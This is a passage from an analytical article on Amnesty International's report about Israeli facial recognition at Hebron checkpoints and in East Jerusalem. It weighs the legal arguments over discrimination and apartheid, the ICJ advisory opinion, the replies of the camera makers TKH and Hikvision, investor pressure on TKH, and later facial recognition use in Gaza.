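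Checkpoint 56, by contrast, stands inside one city, and a resident of Tel Rumeida who passes through it on her way home from the shops is not entering another country. The Covenant gives everyone lawfully in a territory the right to move around in it, and the UN committee that monitors the treaty says that free movement must remain the rule and restrictions the exception. Red Wolf also identifies residents before they present anything.

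The British police are a better comparison because they also use one-to-many recognition in public places. The charge of a double standard might hold against a newspaper, but it fails against Amnesty, which wants to ban the British use as well. In New York, Amnesty also found more cameras compatible with facial recognition in areas with a higher share of non-white residents. By NGO Monitor's own description, the British police search a crowd for people wanted for serious crimes, whereas soldiers in Hebron enrolled whoever walked past.

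These foreign examples do show that facial recognition is not evidence of apartheid in itself. Amnesty needs the discrimination for that.

### Different rules for two populations

Amnesty accepts that unequal treatment under an occupation is not always discrimination. The law of occupation allows, and sometimes requires, an occupying power to treat its own nationals and the local population differently. For example, it must generally leave local law in force rather than impose its own. An Israeli official could therefore argue that the law provides for separate rules for Palestinians in Hebron.

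Amnesty replies that the exception does not cover differences intended to maintain apartheid, or those that contribute to war crimes or breaches of other fundamental norms. The apartheid argument assumes the 2022 finding, so it is circular to anyone who doubts that finding. The war crimes argument does not depend on it, because settling civilians in occupied territory is a war crime under the Rome Statute. If the checkpoints exist to sustain the settlements, the difference in treatment serves an unlawful end.

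The Court reached much the same result without using the word apartheid. It asked whether Israel treats Palestinians differently on grounds such as race, religion or ethnicity, and then whether the difference is reasonable and objective and serves a legitimate public aim. It found that the whole system of restrictions on Palestinians' movement fails this test and amounts to prohibited discrimination. Its passages on movement cover permits, roads, checkpoints and the wall Israel has built in the West Bank, but not facial recognition. Still, a tool that enforces an unlawful restriction can hardly be lawful.

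The cameras in the Jewish Quarter matter more for Jerusalem than for Hebron. Amnesty writes that intrusive surveillance in the occupied territories does not apply to Israeli citizens, but cameras at the Western Wall film Israelis too. Whose faces the police can match and what they do with a match matter more, and neither Amnesty nor NGO Monitor has evidence on that. The inequality is much clearer in Hebron. Issa Amro told Satariano and Mozur that Palestinians are angry because the tools never seem to identify settlers who commit crimes against them. If he is right, the systems in H2 protect settlers from Palestinians but not Palestinians from settlers.

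### Race and intent

Even severe discrimination is not necessarily apartheid. A common objection to the apartheid charge is that Israelis and Palestinians are two nations in conflict over land, not two races, and that Israel distinguishes between citizens and non-citizens as every state does. The treaties on apartheid use the term "racial group", while the Genocide Convention lists national, ethnical, racial and religious groups separately, which suggests that these four words differ in meaning.

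Nawaf Salam, then president of the Court, answered the objection in a declaration printed in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on the legal consequences* (2024). He pointed out that CERD defines racial discrimination to include distinctions of descent and of national or ethnic origin. He added that the tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia identified groups by how people perceived themselves and each other, since no scientific test of race exists. Israeli Jews and Palestinians see themselves as distinct groups, so he treated them as two racial groups in law. This reading is reasonable, but it uses one treaty's broad definition to interpret a term that the other treaties leave undefined.

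Citizenship does not fully explain the difference in treatment either. The Court noted that Israeli law lets Israeli citizens and non-Israeli Jews live in East Jerusalem without restriction, while Palestinians there who are not citizens need a permit that Israel can revoke. But Palestinian citizens of Israel can also live there without restriction.

The second objection is that if Israel restricts Palestinians to stop attacks, it may act unlawfully without intending to keep one group in power over another. Nolte (2024), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Nolte*, held that both apartheid and racial segregation require a special intent of this kind, and that the Court did not have enough information to find a breach of Article 3. Human Rights Watch (2024), which itself accuses Israel of apartheid, replied that his standard would be almost impossible to meet.

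Salam inferred an intention to dominate from the growth of the settlements and from statements by Israeli leaders, including Benjamin Netanyahu's claim in December 2022 that Jews have an exclusive right to all of the Land of Israel. These are evidence of a plan to stay. They also prove an intention to dominate only if keeping the territory permanently, while denying equal rights to the Palestinians in it, necessarily means intending to subordinate them. Salam thought it does. A security motive does not settle the matter, because a government can want both safety and control, and the disagreement is over how much of its conduct safety has to explain.

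### What the Court decided, and what it left open

The UN General Assembly asked for the advisory opinion in December 2022, four months before Amnesty published its report. The Court found by 11 votes to 4 that Israel's continued presence in the occupied territory was unlawful, as Becker records in *Introductory Note to Legal Consequences Arising from the Policies and Practices*. It also found, by 14 votes to 1, that Israel must stop building settlements and remove the settlers. It did not vote separately on apartheid.

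In its reasoning, the Court held that Israeli laws and measures maintain a "near-complete separation" between settlers and Palestinians in the West Bank and East Jerusalem, and that this breaches Article 3 of CERD. It described the separation as physical and legal, since the two communities live apart and under different laws. But Article 3 covers racial segregation as well as apartheid, and the Court did not say which it had found.

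The judges disagreed on whether Israel's policies amounted to apartheid, a question the Court had left open. Salam called the policies "tantamount to apartheid" and counted the restrictions on movement among the inhuman acts. Dire Tladi, a South African judge, also found apartheid, according to Human Rights Watch. In *Declaration of Judge Brant*, Brant agreed that Israel had breached Article 3 and discussed segregation and apartheid, favouring an interpretation that develops over time. Human Rights Watch says two judges, including Nolte, thought the Court should not find apartheid. The Israel Democracy Institute, a research centre in Jerusalem, notes that 14 of the 15 judges wrote separately and sees deep disagreement despite the large majorities.

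Human Rights Watch calls the Court's wording a compromise but says that it still makes Israel responsible for apartheid. That goes further than the text, because segregation alone would breach Article 3. Mareček's commentary on the opinion, *ICJ* (2024), more cautiously says only that the situation "potentially may meet the legal definition". The Court rules on the duties of states, and criminal courts would have to decide whether any individual is guilty of apartheid.

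The opinion therefore strongly supports Amnesty's premises about discrimination and the settlers' security. When Amnesty argued them in 2023, there was no comparable ruling on the movement restrictions as a whole. The opinion gives less support to Amnesty's 2022 finding of apartheid, which also covered Israel itself, an area the Court did not examine. Salam cited the 2022 report, but he listed Amnesty among several bodies that shared a conclusion he had already drawn from the Court's own findings.

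Israel rejects the opinion, which is not binding. The Court did consider Israel's security concerns, though its discussion of movement dealt with them in a single paragraph. Christians for Israel's *International Court of Justice* (2024) wrongly complained that the judges had not considered them at all. West Hawaii Today's *Top UN court says Israel’s occupation of Palestinian territories is illegal* (2024) reported that Israel's foreign ministry called the opinion "fundamentally wrong", and quoted the Israeli position that "the Jewish nation cannot be an occupier in its own land". This objection is more fundamental than the dispute over the word apartheid. If the West Bank were not occupied, the ban on settling civilians there would not apply, and Amnesty would lose its main reason for saying that the army may not scan Palestinians to protect the settlers, though it could still argue from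 privacy.

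## The companies' replies, the wider reception and what followed

Amnesty International also made demands of TKH Security, which belongs to the listed Dutch technology firm TKH Group, and Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance equipment. Amnesty's researchers had seen both companies' cameras in East Jerusalem.

### The cameras in East Jerusalem

In April 2021 Amnesty's researchers saw a TKH camera on police infrastructure near Damascus Gate. In May 2022 they found more in the Old City, some under the Grundig brand, which TKH owns. Amnesty identified two models by comparing the cameras with pictures on TKH's website. One has night vision and is particularly suited to reading number plates, and the other records in 4K resolution. Amnesty does not describe either model as having built-in facial recognition, though separate software could run facial recognition on their footage.

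The researchers also saw dozens of Hikvision cameras in the Old City. In Silwan, the survey team from Tampere University found at least 37 Hikvision devices. Amnesty gives the coordinates of all 37 but not their owners, so readers cannot tell how many belong to the police and how many to settlers.

Hikvision advertises built-in facial recognition for its DeepinView range, and six of the seven models that Amnesty lists are DeepinView cameras. However, Amnesty again identified the cameras by their appearance, and these six are all versions of one bullet-shaped camera with different resolutions and functions, so they may be hard to tell apart on a wall. The seventh model can distinguish people from vehicles, a much more limited function than identifying individuals.

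Amnesty could not say which company supplies the recognition software, and it did not establish that any of the TKH or Hikvision cameras feeds Mabat 2000, the police network. It wrote of a "high risk" in TKH's case and of cameras "potentially" used with facial recognition in Hikvision's, mainly because the cameras stand in the area that the network covers. Hikvision's Israeli distributor, HVI Security Solutions, advertises that police and security forces all over Israel use its products, which strengthens the suspicion. Neither company was among the suppliers reported for Mabat 2000 in its early days, which were VideoTec, Dahua, Sony and Evron, but the police have added many cameras since, so this does not rule either out. None of this evidence shows who equipped the checkpoints in Hebron.

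### What a manufacturer has to do

Amnesty judged the companies by the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Many governments and companies accept the principles as the standard, though they are not a treaty. Under them, a company can cause harm, contribute to harm by others, or be directly linked to it through its products and business partners. A manufacturer whose distributor sells cameras to an abusive police force would normally have at least a direct link. The manufacturer must then use any influence it has over the distributor or the buyer to prevent or reduce the harm.

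A company meets this duty through human rights due diligence. It looks for ways its products could do harm, acts on what it finds, checks whether that worked and reports on it publicly. Following guidance from the UN Development Programme, Amnesty International adds that a company selling into a conflict has to repeat this process at regular intervals and whenever conditions change.

Amnesty concluded that both companies had failed to do adequate due diligence. It knew of no public assessment by either, and neither described its procedures when asked. This is good evidence that they had not reported publicly on the risks, but weaker evidence that they had made no private checks. Amnesty also warned that firms whose equipment helps maintain settlements, and their directors, risk prosecution for complicity in war crimes, a much more serious charge than poor due diligence. Criminal complicity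 generally requires knowledge that one is assisting a crime, and Amnesty produced no evidence of what managers at either company knew.

### What the companies answered

Neither Hikvision nor HVI had replied when the report came out. TKH Security's chief executive wrote on 3 February 2023 that the company had more than 500 distributors and had done no business with Mal-Tech, its former distributor in Israel, "in the past few years". He added that TKH had no direct business relationship with the Israeli security forces and no access to the cameras or their data. Amnesty asked for more detail and later sent its findings. On 28 April he wrote that the relationship with Mal-Tech had ended on 28 August 2019 and that TKH condemned all forms of human rights abuse.

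Some of Amnesty's publicity left out TKH's second reply. Its British press release, *Israel using previously-unreported facial recognition system to 'automate apartheid' against Palestinians*, quotes the vaguer first reply and states that TKH did not respond to further requests for clarification. The report prints the second reply but rightly notes that it left most of the questions unanswered. TKH had not explained why it parted from Mal-Tech, which products Israeli forces used or whether it sold to them indirectly. It also had not described its due diligence or said whether it would give up facial recognition.

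TKH's answers are compatible with what Amnesty saw. Mal-Tech became TKH's official distributor in July 2017 and has a record of supplying the Israeli army and police, according to Who Profits. It could have sold the cameras before August 2019, and they would still have been on the walls in 2021 and 2022. Another dealer could have supplied them instead. Mal-Tech could have settled the matter but did not answer Amnesty's letters. Under the Guiding Principles, the lack of a direct contract does not end TKH's responsibility, but it limits what the company could do about cameras it no longer controls.

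### An investor puts pressure on TKH

The report's clearest consequence was an ultimatum to TKH from one of its shareholders, ASN Impact Investors, a Dutch fund manager that screens companies for their social and environmental record. ASN told Amnesty that it would sell its TKH shares unless the company adopted proper due diligence policies within a year. ASN called the ultimatum "the heaviest tool" it had, and Amnesty announced it in July 2024.

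ASN Impact Investors' *Engagement rapportage Q2-2025* (2025) credits Amnesty's report with prompting the fund manager's first questions to TKH in mid-2023. Talks from late 2023 to early 2025 led TKH to tighten its human rights policy, which it based partly on the UN Guiding Principles. TKH explained the new policy to ASN orally and promised to implement it before the second quarter of 2026, when ASN planned to question the company about its progress. ASN then declared the talks a success and approved TKH for investment again.

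ASN gave its approval based on information and promises, before TKH had shown that the new checks worked. ASN's account also mentions no action on the cameras already in Jerusalem. Amnesty had asked for more than a due diligence policy, including public reports on contracts and a commitment to stop selling facial recognition for mass surveillance.

TKH Group's undated *Statement* describes the change without mentioning Israel or Amnesty. The company writes that it reviewed its procedures to prevent "potential misuse of our technologies". All its businesses would have to assess the human rights risks of their products, regions and customers, and might refuse or drop a customer as a result. TKH planned to introduce the procedures during 2025. The UN Global Compact's *Company Information* shows that TKH joined the compact, a voluntary initiative for responsible business, on 26 August 2024. This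 was about a month after ASN's ultimatum became public, but the timing alone does not show that the ultimatum led TKH to join.

In the chapter on consumers and end users in its *Annual Report 2025*, TKH Group says that its current policies include no mechanism for monitoring compliance with the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, and no measures for remedying harm to human rights. The company considered adding a policy for end users but decided that its existing policies and an updated complaints procedure would be enough. The main risk it identifies for consumers and end users is a leak of their data. Passers-by whom the police film with a TKH camera face a different risk, because the customer can harm them by using the camera as intended.

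If TKH had built a working system to find and remedy misuse of its cameras, it would have had an obvious reason to describe it in the chapter. The omission does not prove that TKH abandoned its promise to ASN, because the chapter deals mainly with data protection and the promised checks concern the choice of customers.

### How others received the report

The New York Times article by Satariano and Mozur brought the report to a large audience. NGO Monitor complains that the newspaper echoed Amnesty's claims "uncritically". The complaint has some basis, because two of the people quoted in support, the activist Issa Amro and Ori Givati of Breaking the Silence, were already critics of the army's conduct in Hebron. But the article also included the army's statement, reported the number of Israelis killed in Palestinian attacks that year, and attributed the phrase "automated apartheid" to the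 report in its headline.

NGO Monitor also says Amnesty named the camera companies to further a "BDS agenda", meaning the campaign for boycotts, divestment and sanctions against Israel. Some of Amnesty's demands do overlap with that campaign. It asked businesses to stop supplying technology that helps maintain the settlements or apartheid, and it asked states to suspend all transfers of arms and security equipment to Israel. But it also wants manufacturers to stop making facial recognition for mass surveillance anywhere, and it welcomed ASN's ultimatum, which left TKH a way to keep ASN as an investor.

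In the Netherlands, the trade publication Security Management covered the story because of TKH. Its article, *Kritiek Amnesty International op slimme camera's in Israël*, attributed the claims about the purpose of the surveillance to Amnesty. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OPT* summarised the report together with the companies' comments, including TKH's denial.

Other organisations made firmer claims about TKH than Amnesty had. *TKH Group NV*, a company profile by the American Quaker organisation AFSC, says that TKH's subsidiary sells cameras to the Israeli police and settlements, and that many of the TKH cameras in East Jerusalem can recognise faces. Amnesty had found the cameras but had not identified who sold them, and the two TKH models it described were notable for reading number plates and for high resolution. The Rights Forum (2024), a Dutch group that campaigns on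 Israel and the Palestinians, listed TKH among companies of concern on the basis of Amnesty's research. It referred to cameras "supplied by TKH" without saying how they got to Jerusalem.

Amnesty's wording changed too. In 2023 it warned of a high risk that the police were using TKH's cameras together with Mabat 2000. Its July 2024 announcement called the cameras "likely to be part of" the network, but presented no new evidence for the stronger claim.

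### Amnesty's demands and their fate

Amnesty International addressed its recommendations to five groups. The main ones were:

- Israel should stop using facial recognition to identify Palestinians in the occupied territories, investigate and remedy violations that such tools have caused, end arbitrary restrictions on movement and remove the settlements.
- Other states should prevent companies based in their countries from supplying surveillance technology that helps to maintain apartheid or the settlements. They should also ban one-to-many facial recognition, including its export.
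- TKH and Hikvision should adopt due diligence policies, make sure that their distributors sell only to customers who respect human rights, and publish their government contracts.
- All businesses that sell facial recognition products should stop making those that enable mass surveillance, and delete any biometric data that they acquired illegitimately.
- The UN General Assembly should support a ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance and revive its Special Committee against Apartheid, which it first set up in 1962 to deal with South Africa.

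Amnesty saw no improvement in Israel's conduct in the first year after the report. In July 2024 its researcher Matt Mahmoudi described an "escalating surveillance-enabled crackdown" on Palestinians' freedom of movement and assembly. He did not name the systems involved, so his remark is not evidence about Red Wolf specifically.

The European Union has partly met the demand for a ban within its own borders. Since February 2025, its AI Act has forbidden police to identify people in public places with live facial recognition, except in certain serious cases. The Act does not stop European companies from exporting such systems. The European Commission proposed the law in 2021, two years before Amnesty's report, so the report cannot have prompted it.

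In September 2024, after the International Court of Justice had found Israel's presence in the occupied territory unlawful, the UN General Assembly gave Israel 12 months to withdraw. Israel had not withdrawn by September 2025, when the deadline passed and Amnesty International published *Pull the Plug*, a briefing for states, public institutions and companies. Amnesty counted investors, universities and charities as companies, so the briefing addressed a much wider group than the makers of surveillance cameras.

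Some investors have gone further than ASN did. In October 2025 the Dutch pension fund PME said it had sold its holdings in several companies with ties to the Palestinian territories. Bloomberg's *Dutch Pension Funds Are Latest Investors to Cut Israel Risk* (2025) lists the travel company Booking Holdings, the cement maker Cemex and the communications firm Motorola Solutions among them. PME attributed the decision to several months of its own due diligence and talks with the companies. The sale is part of a broader retreat by investors, of whom only ASN names *Automated Apartheid* as its starting point.

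### Facial recognition in Gaza

The army began using facial recognition in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Sheera Frenkel reported in the New York Times in March 2024 that Israeli military intelligence first used it to look for hostages and then, during the ground offensive, to identify people suspected of ties to Hamas. Soldiers put cameras at checkpoints on the roads that displaced people were using. According to her sources, the army used Google Photos and software from the Israeli company Corsight, and sometimes wrongly identified civilians as wanted militants.

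In both Hebron and Gaza, the army scanned people at checkpoints without their consent. But Amnesty did not research Gaza and could not identify the software behind Red Wolf. Frenkel's account of Corsight and Google Photos therefore does not show that the two programmes share software or a database.
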